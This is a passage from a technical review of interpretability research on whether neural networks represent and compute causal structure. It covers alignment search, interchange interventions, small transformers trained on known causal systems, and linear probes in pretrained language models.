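W is the alignment map. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap in step 3 as

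ĥ = W⁻¹((I − D)·W·h_base + D·W·h_source)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a matrix of 0s and 1s that picks out the coordinates to replace. In the original method, W is a rotation and researchers choose the number of coordinates by trial and error. *Boundless* distributed alignment search, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too, by letting each coordinate be partly replaced at first.

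A linear map can find only variables that lie along straight directions in the activations. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, store the position of a symbol in the size of an activation pattern instead. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of this kind in a pretrained large language model.

### Reading an accuracy score

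The result of the search is the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. If the base and the source are always the same input, this share is ordinary accuracy.

A high score can be misleading. In the network with two neurons, swapping h₁, the wrong choice, gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, or 94%. But the algorithm predicts no change for 12 of those pairs, so a swap that did nothing would score 75%. The network gets three of the four cases where the answer should change right. The score is also an average, so it can hide a rare failure that always occurs on the same kind of input. Researchers can use Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' theory to measure the worst case instead.

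Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network they had trained to compare pairs of objects. They tried three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. One computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, one computes this only for the first pair, and one stores the first object and leaves the rest to the last step. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Intermediate variables | Best score with distributed alignment search | Best score searching groups of neurons |
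|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 100% | 60% |
| Equality of the first pair | 99% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 55% | 54% |

The search scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of three attempts and comes from the swaps that the researchers used to train the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested the method on untrained networks with random weights. It found nothing in small ones, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. With enough neurons, the method can therefore find a way to steer even a random network.

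Another experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. The researchers used BERT, a 2018 language model, after further training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". The algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and the search found activations that matched it perfectly. But the researchers could then split those activations into one part for each word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. At that layer, BERT had stored "taxi" and "car" separately and had not yet computed how they were related. The same split failed on the network for pairs of objects, with a score of about 51%, so that network had computed whether the objects were equal.

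In the example of the coin, the gauge and the lamp, researchers might find activations that seem to contain the product P(Z=1) · P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=1). Before concluding that the network multiplied the two probabilities, they should check whether they can change one without changing the other.

A swap can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including boundless distributed alignment search, move activations away from their natural range. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. But an unnatural state could activate a normally idle part of the network, which might happen to give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The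 experiment would then support an algorithm that the network never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing unnatural activations during the search.

### Three algorithms for the same causal question

To apply the computation definition, researchers need an algorithm to look for. The causal system itself is usually the wrong choice because its variables are the coin, the gauge and the lamp, while an algorithm's variables are quantities like the coin's probability of heads. The computation definition therefore avoids the main problem with the correspondence definition, which required the network's parts to affect one another as the coin, the gauge and the lamp do.

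At least three algorithms give the correct answer of 0.5 for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)):

```
TABLE
  K      := the entry that matches the prompt
  answer := the answer stored in entry K

ADJUSTMENT FORMULA
  W(z)   := P(Z=z)
  L(z)   := P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z)
  answer := W(0)*L(0) + W(1)*L(1)

SIMULATION OF THE ALTERED MODEL
  W(z)   := P(Z=z)
  G      := the gauge's rule, replaced by "always 1"
  R(z,x) := W(z) * (probability that G gives x when the coin is z)
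  answer := sum over z and x of R(z,x) * P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z)
```

The simulation goes through every combination of coin and gauge. With the gauge at 1, R is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. With the gauge at 0, R is 0 for both. The lamp is lit only for heads with the gauge at 1, so the answer is 0.5.

Researchers can distinguish the table from the other two algorithms by carrying over the coin's probabilities, W, just as they could distinguish the lookup network from the adjusting network. To tell simulation from the adjustment formula, they have to look for a variable representing the gauge's rule, G, which the formula lacks because it never uses the gauge's reliability.

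The original example can't reveal G, however. Its lamp ignores the gauge, so changing the gauge's rule would leave the answer at 0.5. We need a lamp that depends on both:

- **First prompt.** The coin is fair. The lamp lights only if the coin shows heads and the gauge shows 1. Somebody forces the gauge to 1. The right answer is 0.5.
- **Second prompt.** The coin lands heads with probability 0.7. The gauge matches the coin 90% of the time, and nobody touches it. The lamp lights with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.4 on tails, whatever the gauge shows. The right answer is 0.75.

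Researchers then carry one variable over from the second prompt into a run on the first. The algorithms predict these answers:

| Variable carried over | Table | Adjustment formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table entry, K | 0.75 | – | – |
| Coin's probabilities, W | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lamp's probabilities | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gauge's rule, G | – | – | 0.45 |

Carrying over G undoes the intervention without changing the prompt. The gauge again matches the coin 90% of the time, so the probability of heads and a gauge reading of 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

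The middle rows are the same for the formula and the simulation because the formula describes the same calculation in less detail, leaving out G and the individual runs. A network that simulates would therefore also pass the tests for the formula, and only a search for G would reveal the extra steps.

These steps affect what else the network can do. If somebody forces the coin instead of the gauge, a simulating network can replace the coin's rule and keep the rest of its procedure, while a network that has only the formula for the gauge would need another formula.

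### Whether a network needs a separate do-operation

The simulation handles interventions with a special step that overwrites a rule. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that causal inference doesn't require such a step, and that ordinary probability is enough as long as the model covers both the world that produced the data and the world in which somebody intervenes.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' main example is a survey about aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin and also have longer headaches, so larger doses can go with longer headaches even if aspirin works. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write one joint probability distribution for two worlds. In the observed world, the dose depends on how bad the headache is, while in the second world, somebody assigns the dose. Both worlds have the same distribution of headaches and the same effect of aspirin.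 The average headache length after an assigned dose is then an ordinary expected value in the second world.

For the coin, the gauge and the lamp, the second world has its own variables Z\*, X\* and Y\*. The coin is fair in both worlds, the lamp copies the coin in both, and X\* is always 1, so P(Y\*=1) is 0.5. This calculation only multiplies and adds probabilities. On this view, do-notation is shorthand for describing the second world.

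If this is right, a network may be able to reason about interventions even if researchers can't find a "do" component in it. The network might treat "somebody forced the gauge to 1" as one more fact to condition on, using the same machinery as for "the gauge shows 1".

The argument still requires causal knowledge, in the form of assumptions about what the two worlds share. Somebody has to know that the coin and the lamp work the same way in both worlds and that the gauge doesn't, and nobody can learn this from the observed frequencies. Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree that causal questions require substantial assumptions, and they think their disagreement with Pearl is mostly about how broadly to use the word "statistical".

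Researchers can test for these shared parts without finding a do-operation. Changing the network's value for the coin's probability of heads should change its answers about both worlds, while changing its value for the gauge's reliability should change only its answers about the observed world.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also question the standard rule for counterfactuals, which keeps all the noise from the actual case. Suppose a friend had a long headache after a small dose of aspirin, and we want to know how a larger dose would have worked. It makes sense to keep the severity of the headache the same. But if some of the noise comes from small manufacturing differences between tablets, we have little reason to expect the same difference in another tablet.

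This also affects the earlier conclusion that if somebody had forced the coin to tails, a gauge that correctly showed 1 would have shown 0. That is certain only if the gauge was accurate in that run because of a lasting condition, such as a firm connection. If errors occur independently in each reading, the probability of a 0 is 0.8. A network's answer of 0.8 may therefore reflect a different assumption about the noise, so researchers should specify the source of the noise before counting that answer as a failure of abduction.

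### Models that sample their output

The definition of causal abstraction above does not account for chance, but language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This makes it less clear what a model would have answered if the prompt had been different. That question is about within-model causality and is separate from any counterfactual question in the prompt.

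Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proposes a simple answer: run the model on the other prompt. If the model answered y to the prompt x, the probability that it would have answered y\* to a different prompt x\* is

P\*(y\* | y, x, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

The actual answer, y, makes no difference to what the model would have answered if the prompt had been different. To prove this, Beckers represents the model as a causal model in which each token is genuinely random, with probabilities that depend on all the tokens before it. The actual run provides information only about tokens whose causes stay the same, and a new prompt changes the causes of every token in the answer. Counterfactuals about a changed prompt are therefore the same as predictions, although the two usually differ.

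The result depends on treating the randomness as part of the model's mechanism. In Pearl's framework, each token would instead be a fixed function of the earlier tokens and a hidden noise term, and many choices of function and noise fit the same behaviour. Suppose a model says "yes" to one prompt with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.5, and it has just said "yes" to the first. The probability that it would have said "yes" to the second could be 0 or 1 depending on how we set up the noise, while Beckers's method always gives 0.5.

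Computers sample using pseudo-random numbers, which they calculate from a starting value such as the time of day. A completely literal causal model would include this calculation, so what the language model would have said to another prompt could depend on when somebody ran it. But Beckers argues that people who ask what it would have said intend the sampling to be random.

Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues instead store the random numbers from the actual run and reuse them for the new prompt, which favours answers close to the original. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely under both prompts, and it picked 1. Under their method, it would certainly have picked 1 with the other prompt too, while under Beckers's, all 1,000 numbers remain equally likely. Reusing the random numbers helps when comparing several models with few samples. It is less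 suitable for explaining an answer by finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

Beckers deals only with changes to the prompt, but the analysis also helps with experiments on activations. A language model is deterministic until it samples a token, so the equation for causal abstraction still applies to the computation before sampling, as long as researchers compare the algorithm's prediction with the model's probabilities rather than with one sampled answer.

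Written reasoning is harder to test because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. If researchers change the third line of a model's reasoning, the model samples everything after it again, and the result can vary between runs. A single continuation that reaches the predicted answer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the proposed algorithm. Researchers would have to generate many continuations and compare how often they reach each answer with what the algorithm predicts.

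## Experiments on small transformers trained on known causal systems

Nobody knows exactly which causal systems produced a large language model's training text, so it is hard to check the model's activations against the truth. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a causal system themselves, generating text from it and training a small transformer on that text. They then know every variable, arrow and probability that the network could have learned. They can also omit chosen facts from the text and test whether the network infers them. Small networks train quickly, so researchers can train dozens of copies to check that a result does not depend on one lucky run.

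Finding a match is not enough, however, because the training data can make a match inevitable. Early studies of attention have this problem.

### Reading causal graphs from attention

An attention head's weights form a table of how much each token position draws on each of the others, and a causal graph can be written as a similar table with an entry for every arrow. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that training can make the two tables match. In their task, a causal graph that is fixed across sequences links the token positions, so the fifth token might always depend on the second. The probabilities differ from one sequence to the next, so the network has to estimate them from the sequence itself. If no token has more than one direct cause, training a simplified two-layer transformer encodes the graph in its first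 attention layer.

The proof depends on mutual information, which measures how much one token reveals about another. Training pushes the first attention layer to link the pairs of tokens with the highest mutual information. Information can be lost but not gained as it passes along a chain of causes, so no earlier token reveals more about a token than its direct cause does. The layer therefore learns to attend to the direct cause.

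Mutual information has no direction, so the direction of the arrows comes from the order of the data. Causes always come before their effects, and the network can only attend to earlier tokens. Suppose every sequence lists the coin, the gauge and the lamp in that order. The coin is the best predictor of the lamp, so the lamp's position attends to the coin, which is its actual cause. If the sequences leave out the coin, the gauge is the best remaining predictor and the lamp's position attends to that instead, although the gauge has no effect on the lamp.

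Mohammadpour and Franke object on this basis that within-model and behind-data causality coincide by design in such experiments. Nichani, Damian and Lee's network comes close to meeting the correspondence definition, but only because the best earlier predictor in their data is always the direct cause. Their graph was also the same for every sequence. *Selective induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) later introduced a task in which the structure varies and the transformer has to pick the right one from the context.

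Mohammadpour and Franke raise the same objection to *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023), but it applies less well to that paper. Rohekar and colleagues used existing networks, which classified the sentiment of a text or recommended items to users, instead of training new ones on simple artificial sequences. They calculated a causal graph from the attention weights for each input.

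Rohekar and colleagues start from a structural causal model in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, X = GX + U. Solving for X gives X = (I − G)⁻¹U, where I is the identity matrix. An attention layer's output has a similar form, Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V contains a vector for each token. They treat A as the counterpart of (I − G)⁻¹, up to a rescaling, and V as the noise. A standard causal discovery algorithm then finds tokens that become independent once certain others are held fixed, and uses these independencies to draw arrows between tokens.

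This method produces a graph from any attention matrix. Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is among those the algorithm can't rule out, but they assume that a structural causal model generated every training sequence and that each token can be recovered from its own output vector. They therefore partly assume that the attention weights match the causes behind the data, and their experiments don't test this match against a known graph.

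In a follow-up, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) came closer to a test. They gave sequences of random legal moves to transformers trained on real games of Othello and chess. The networks were more likely to continue with a legal move when the method found a clear causal structure in their attention. In one Othello game, the graph correctly showed that the opening move had made the third move possible by flipping a disc. These results link attention patterns to legal play, but the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the moves changed. They acknowledge that attention alone supports only claims of association, and that drawing causal arrows requires further assumptions.

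*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) recovers causal graphs from transformers that forecast time series by measuring how strongly each forecast depends on each past value. The method relies on assumptions under which past data are enough to identify the graph.

### Inferring a hidden common cause

The system behind Mohammadpour and Franke's own, shuffled training data works like a coin and two gauges. The coin is fair, and each gauge independently shows the coin's side with probability p. The training text consists of triplets of symbols, one for the coin and one for each gauge, in random order. Three such systems, called contexts, have p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each context has its own six symbols, two for the sides of the coin and two for the readings of each gauge.

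When the coin's symbol comes last, the network has to predict it from the gauges. Suppose p = 0.8 and the first gauge shows heads. This reading is four times as likely if the coin shows heads as if it shows tails (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds of heads are 4 to 1. A second gauge showing heads raises the odds by another factor of 4, to 16 to 1, while one showing tails returns them to 1 to 1.

Mohammadpour and Franke work with the logarithm of the odds because adding is easier than multiplying. Each reading of heads adds λ = ln(p / (1 − p)), and each reading of tails subtracts it. For p = 0.8, λ is ln 4, or about 1.39.

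| Gauge readings so far | Log-odds of heads | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1.39 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Heads, heads | 2.77 | 16/17 ≈ 0.94 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

A network could memorise these few numbers for each context. To test for memorisation, the researchers picked one context per network and never trained the network to predict the coin after both gauges in that context. They also blocked later tokens from attending to the coin's symbol in those triplets. To predict the coin correctly, the network would have to apply what it had learned in the other two contexts about combining two readings.

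The experiment used 45 networks, 15 for each choice of held-out context. Each network had two layers, one attention head per layer and 4,051 parameters. The networks predicted accurately in the contexts they had fully trained on. In the held-out cases their errors were about ten times as large, though still far smaller than those of a random baseline. Once the coin's side was in the input, the networks also correctly used it, rather than the other gauge, to predict the remaining gauge. Changing the coin's side strongly changed the prediction, while changing the other gauge's reading had almost no effect.

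Because the networks are so small, the researchers could follow the calculation from start to finish:

1. **Symbols.** The network's vector for each symbol is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the variable (the coin or one of the gauges) and one for its value (heads or tails). The network received only arbitrary symbols, so it must have learned this from which symbols occur together. The two values lie further apart in contexts with more reliable gauges.
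2. **Attention.** One attention layer does nearly all the useful work, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. It roughly averages the vectors of the symbols so far. Two readings of heads average to heads, while heads and tails cancel. The result lies along a direction that the researchers call the belief coordinate, which points to heads, to tails or to neither.
3. **Normalisation.** The belief coordinate is the same after one reading of heads as after two. The network tells these cases apart in its last step before the output, layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size.

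The third step works because, in each context, the parts of the vectors that stand for the coin and the two gauges add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. After two readings, this variable part is much shorter, while the part for heads has kept its length. Suppose the variable part has length 1 after one reading and the heads part, at right angles to it, has length 0.2. After the whole vector is rescaled to length 1, the heads part is 0.2/√(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.20. After two readings it is 0.2/√(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.37, nearly twice as much. Under Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, the log-odds should double, so the rescaling comes close to the right answer.

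It also explains most of the errors in the held-out context. The log-odds there matched λ with one reading but fell short of 2λ with two agreeing readings, because the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. The researchers traced the shortfall to several small misalignments between parts of the network.

The belief coordinate might still have been a by-product that the network did not use. Mohammadpour and Franke therefore changed it directly after the attention step and measured two predictions, one for the coin and one for the gauge that had not yet appeared. If the coordinate represents a belief about the coin, both should change, and Bayes's rule fixes how they are related:

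P(gauge shows heads) = p · P(coin shows heads) + (1 − p) · (1 − P(coin shows heads))

With p = 0.8, an edit that raises the coin's probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.80 should raise the gauge's from 0.50 to 0.68, and one that raises the coin's to 0.94 should raise the gauge's to 0.76. The networks' predictions followed this relationship closely, especially for the most reliable gauges. After two readings, the same edit's effect on the coin's log-odds was larger by about the factor expected from the normalisation step.

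This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because if a network stored separate answers for the coin and the gauge, nothing would keep them consistent after an edit. Some edits pushed the belief coordinate beyond the values it takes on real inputs, so the smaller edits are more trustworthy. The networks meet the representation definition for the coin's hidden value, and they come close to meeting the computation definition for one algorithm, Bayesian updating from effects to a cause.

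But this algorithm is still at the level of association. The training text contains no interventions, and a different causal system would produce exactly the same text. In that system, the first gauge is random, the coin copies it with probability p, and the second gauge copies the coin with probability p. Forcing the first gauge would change the coin there but not in the original system. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their setup can't reveal the coin's precise causal role. Their networks can infer an unseen cause, which is similar to abduction, but they can't learn the direction of causation from this text.

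The experiment also casts doubt on reading causal graphs from attention. The useful attention layer used the same pattern at each position regardless of the symbols there, so its weights looked the same whether it was averaging two gauges or a gauge and the coin. A graph drawn from those weights would not show which symbol stood for the common cause.

### Counterfactual answers from reports of interventions

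To learn the direction of the arrows, a network needs reports of interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte supplied them in their test of Pearl's 2018 claim that fitting a stream of data can't take a system beyond association. Each of their causal systems has four variables, with

Vⱼ := wⱼⱼ + Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼ·Vᵢ + Uⱼ

where wⱼⱼ is a constant, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from Vᵢ to Vⱼ, and Uⱼ is a small amount of random noise. The four constants and six arrow strengths can each be −1, 0 or 1, and a strength of 0 means that there is no arrow. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. Each one has an arbitrary four-letter name, such as ARTQ.

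The network learned to predict the next token in two kinds of string:

- *Data strings* name a system, force up to two of its variables to random values, and list the noisy values that result.
- *Inference strings* name a system, give one or two observed values, and force up to two variables. They then list the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable.

The inference strings require abduction, which means estimating the noise terms from the observation. For example, if V₂ was 3 in the system V₁ := U₁ and V₂ := V₁ + U₂, the best estimate is that each noise term contributed 1.5, because both vary by the same amount. If somebody had forced V₁ to 0, V₂ would have been about 1.5. A network that ignored the observation would output 0. The gap between the two answers can be large because the researchers drew the observed values evenly from −5 to 5, a range that extends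 far beyond the usual noise values.

For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, the training text contained data strings but no inference strings. The 12-layer transformer therefore saw the results of interventions on these systems but never a counterfactual answer about them. When the researchers asked for such answers, its predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. Its error was nearly the same, 0.017, on the systems with both kinds of string. Numbers in the artificial language have one decimal place, so both of the transformer's errors are smaller than the 0.1 gap between neighbouring numbers.

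The network never saw the answers, so it can't have memorised them. It must have learned something about each of the 1,000 systems from the data strings and combined this with a method for answering counterfactual questions that it had learned from the other systems. It also performed well on average under a wide range of interventions, as the robustness definition requires, if we count predicting a value as a decision and the size of the error as a loss. However, the 1,000 systems are new combinations of the same ten numbers, so the test does not show that the method would work on systems with more variables or different kinds of equation.

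The evidence from inside the network is weaker. The researchers trained linear probes to read each of the ten numbers from the activations at the last letter of a system's name, then tested them on 1,000 other systems. Each number has three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probes did no better than that in the first layer, as expected if the names are arbitrary. Accuracy rose around layer 5. In the best layer for each number, accuracy was nearly 100% for the first constant, w₁₁, but only 50% for the last one, w₄₄. For the six arrows, it ranged from 65% to 77%.

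These scores are low for a network whose answers are nearly perfect. If the probes' errors were independent, even the best probes for the ten numbers would all be right for only about 2% of systems. The network must have more information than the linear probes can read from this position. It may store the information nonlinearly, or compute some of it at later tokens.

Another possibility is that the probes looked for the wrong quantities. To predict data strings, it helps to know each variable's average when nobody intervenes. For V₁ this average is the same as the constant, w₁₁. For V₂ it is w₂₂ + w₁₂·w₁₁, so the constant is mixed up with the effect of V₁. Somebody who knew only the average could name w₂₂ correctly in 19 out of 27 equally likely cases, or 70%. The same calculation for the other constants gives figures very close to the probes' scores:

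| Constant | Best probe accuracy | Accuracy from knowing only the variable's average |
|---|---|---|
| w₁₁ | 100% | 100% |
| w₂₂ | 70% | 70% |
| w₃₃ | 56% | 58% |
| w₄₄ | 50% | 52% |

The agreement could be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain the scores for the arrows. A simple follow-up would be to train probes on the averages and see whether they do better. If they do, this part of the activations contains the results of the causal system rather than the separate constants that produce them. Changing one constant in the system would then require changing several numbers in the network to match.

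Butkus and Kriegeskorte also edited the network's layer 3 activations for the system ARTQ, which has no arrow from V₁ to V₂. They adjusted them until the probe for w₁₂ output 1 instead of 0, then let the network finish answering a counterfactual question. Its predictions changed to those that would be correct if the arrow existed. This is the right kind of test for the representation definition because it changes a mechanism and compares the new answers with a calculated result.

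The short version of the paper shows only this one edit, and the choice of layer 3 is puzzling. The probe for w₁₂ was right only 40% of the time there, barely better than chance, and didn't reach 76% until layer 7. An early edit has more layers in which to take effect, but a probe that usually misreads a number is a poor guide to changing it. Pushing activations can easily change a probe's output, but it is much harder to explain why the network's answers would then change correctly. One success could be luck, so a success rate over many systems, arrows and questions would be far more convincing.

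In a longer version presented at NeurIPS 2025, Butkus and Kriegeskorte again conclude that the network combines discovered causal structures with a learned method of counterfactual inference. In a series of posts about the longer paper, Butkus (2025) mentions both linear and nonlinear probes and further quantitative results on the edits. Nonlinear probes could recover information that linear ones missed, but a more powerful probe is also more likely to do some of the calculation itself.

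The short paper's evidence indicates that the network partly meets the representation definition. Its activations contain some information about each system's causal structure, and in at least one case its answers depend on that information as they should. The probes and the edit do not test whether separate parts of the network stand for V₁ to V₄, as the correspondence definition requires, or whether the network infers the noise, changes a variable and recomputes in that order, as the computation definition requires.

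### Inferring noise and using it again

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, focus on noise. Their networks must learn each system from the prompt instead of remembering it from training. A prompt contains up to 50 pairs of numbers (x, y) from a system y = βx + u, where β is the same for every pair and the noise u varies. The network must then predict what y would have been in one specified pair if x had taken a new value.

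Suppose β = 2 and the prompt points to the pair x = 1, y = 5. The noise was 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. If x had been 4, y would have been 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The network has to estimate β from the pairs, because the prompt doesn't state it.

Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network learned to answer accurately, and the transformer needed the fewest pairs. Transformers also handled more complicated equations, including one in which the noise multiplies the result instead of adding to it. On that equation, an eight-layer transformer had an average squared error of 0.044, compared with a variance of 0.789 in the correct answers. Networks did badly if their training systems came from only a few settings of the hidden parameter that determines the typical values of β and the noise.

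But the network can get these answers right without representing the noise. Miller and colleagues prove that for a broad class of equations, the counterfactual answer is a direct function of the observed values and the new x. In the example, the network could add β times the change in x to the observed y, 5 + 2 × (4 − 1) = 11, without ever calculating u = 3. With multiplicative noise, y = βxu, the answer is the observed y times the ratio of the new x to the old x, so the network doesn't need β either.

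Their evidence from inside the network concerns attention. A transformer they trained without attention layers did not learn the task at all. This was inevitable, because without attention the network has access to the new value of x at the end of the prompt but not to any of the pairs. In a more informative experiment, they divided eight attention heads among different numbers of layers. Networks with four or eight layers did best, while a single layer with all eight heads did no better with 50 pairs than with one. The task therefore seems to require several steps in sequence, such as finding the right pair and then combining its values with an estimate of β.

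The researchers also looked at attention patterns in a harder task. The prompt described how the numbers of predators and prey changed over time, under equations with random noise, and the network had to predict how they would have changed from a different starting point with the same noise. In an eight-layer network without feedforward blocks, a head in the second layer copied information forward from the previous token, and five later heads attended most to the current token and less to earlier ones. This fits with the network copying values from the original sequence. But the attention patterns don't show which quantities it copies, and the three kinds of recurrent network also learned the task, all with somewhat lower errors than the standard transformer.

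This study therefore provides no direct internal evidence for any of the three steps of counterfactual inference. The evidence for abduction is that the networks give the right answers for the particular pair in question. For action, the prompt supplies the new x, and the experiments don't test whether the networks overwrite a stored value. The evidence for prediction also comes only from the outputs. The networks perform well across many changes to x, so they meet a narrow version of the robustness definition, but the study doesn't test the other definitions.

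Researchers could check for the noise with an interchange intervention. They would look for activations that encode u, and replace those for u = 3 with those from another prompt where u = −1. If the network uses the inferred noise, its answer should change from 11 to 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. If it instead adds β times the change in x to the observed y, there may be no activations that produce this result when replaced.

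### What small networks can't show about large ones

These experiments are good evidence about what next-token training can do. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's result is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict text must stay at the level of association. Training on ordinary text may not have the same effect, since the conditions in these studies were unusually favourable.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network saw up to 3,000 data strings about each system. The interventions in them were random, unlike most of the actions that ordinary text describes. A large language model may read only a few reports about a particular cause and effect, some of them false. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's training text also contained correct counterfactual answers, calculated by a program, for 58,049 systems. Miller and colleagues trained their networks only on such answers. Most text contains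 far fewer worked examples, and they may be wrong.

The tasks also make it easy to identify the variables. The four variables V₁ to V₄ have the same labels in every string, and each of Mohammadpour and Franke's symbols stands for exactly one value of one variable. A large language model has to infer that "the lamp came on" and "there was light in the hall" may describe the same event, and it has to do this for any number of variables at once. The small networks' method of counting gauge readings depends on three variables whose vectors sum to zero, and there is no obvious way to extend it to a story with twenty facts. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models, though large models may also use similarities between symbols and approximate Bayesian calculations.

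Greater size could make a network more or less likely to use a general method. A network with 4,051 parameters has little room for separate solutions, which may encourage it to use the same calculation in every context. A large network has room for a general method as well as many memorised cases and shortcuts, and could use different ones for different questions. But it may also learn general methods that don't fit in a tiny one. In the study that fine-tuned larger pretrained models on invented worlds of true/false variables, the models learned individual causal rules but struggled to combine them, so success in a small network trained from scratch is a poor guide to what a bigger one will do.

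Small networks are more useful than pretrained language models for testing the methods that researchers apply to large networks. When a probe correctly reads only half the values from a small network that answers almost perfectly, researchers who know the true system can find out what the probe missed. In a pretrained language model, they would first have to guess which variables to look for, and a low score could equally mean that the network doesn't represent those variables.

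## Measurements inside pretrained language models

High probe scores, like low ones, can be hard to interpret. A probe may find the right answer to a causal question in a pretrained language model's activations even when the model answers wrongly in the same run. Either the model has computed something that its answer doesn't reflect, or the probe is detecting something else.

### A right signal and a wrong answer

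In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a gap of this kind on 80 CLadder questions whose stated facts contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested nine open-weight models: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, plus Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

For each question, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They used a linear probe, trained only on questions whose facts agree with common sense, to predict the answer that the story supports from one layer's activations. They took the model's own answer from its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

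The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 in every model, while the models' own accuracy was between 0.350 and 0.525. Size made little difference to the models' own accuracy beyond the smallest model, with Qwen2.5-1.5B scoring 0.475 and Qwen2.5-72B 0.500.

Several checks rule out simple explanations. "Yes" was the right answer to 47.5% of the questions, so a lopsided answer key can't explain the models' low scores. The probe still scored at least 0.919 at layers 8 and 16, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Sending activations from intermediate layers straight to the model's output step gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, so the probe wasn't reading a finished "yes" or "no". Probes trained on random labels scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower than those trained on the real labels.

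Ding and Zhang use a two-by-two table to separate the possible outcomes:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe finds the supported answer** | Signal and answer agree | Causal tongue-tie |
| **Probe does not find it** | Causal parrot | No signal and no right answer |

A benchmark score measures only whether a model's answers are correct. A causal parrot, which repeats causal statements from its training text without reasoning about causes, gets full marks, while a model that answers incorrectly fails even if its activations contain the correct answer.

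But a probe can't reliably show which row a model belongs in. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's small network answered almost perfectly although linear probes misread much of its causal system, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not have used the information to answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "yes" to all 80 questions, which made them right on 38. Because the probe succeeded on nearly every question, the table places those 38 answers in the top left cell.

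Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on questions where common sense is right, barely above its 50.0% on the others. Guessing, or a habit of answering "yes", fits these scores better than Ding and Zhang's explanation that the models answer wrongly because they revert to common sense. If they did, they should do well when common sense is right.

### What the probe is reading

Each question about whether one thing causes another has a reversed version, which swaps the cause and the effect. The probe seems to have been scored on both versions, because accuracies such as 0.994 are possible on 160 questions (159 right) but not on 80. A probe could do well on these pairs by detecting whether the question mentions the two things in the same order as the story. The random-label test can't detect this shortcut because it gives both versions the same label. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly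 confounded with the question's format, and they base their main claim about the probe on a stricter set of tests.

An early version of those tests had the same structure as the coin, the gauge and the lamp. In 20 stories, a common cause linked two things that did not affect each other. The probe for Qwen2.5-14B indicated a direct effect in all 20.

The researchers then wrote clearer stories of six kinds, 24 of each. The first three kinds described a direct effect, a common cause and a mere correlation. The fourth used the word "cause" although the evidence contradicted it. The last two reported identical observed frequencies, and only the results of an intervention showed whether there was a direct effect or a common cause.

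The probe and the model both scored 100% on every kind of story. Qwen2.5-14B answered "yes" to all 48 stories with a direct effect and "no" to the other 96. This is good behavioural evidence that the model can use a report of an intervention to choose between two causal graphs. However, there were no cases where the probe found the right answer and the model failed to give it. The probe also read layer 48, the model's last, so it may have detected only the answer the model was about to output.

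Another result suggests that the probe had not found the information the model relied on. When the researchers excluded both kinds of story with matching frequencies from the probe's training, its accuracy on those direct-effect stories fell to 2 out of 24 (0.083). The model still answered all 24 correctly. Ding and Zhang treat this as a limit on how well the probe generalises.

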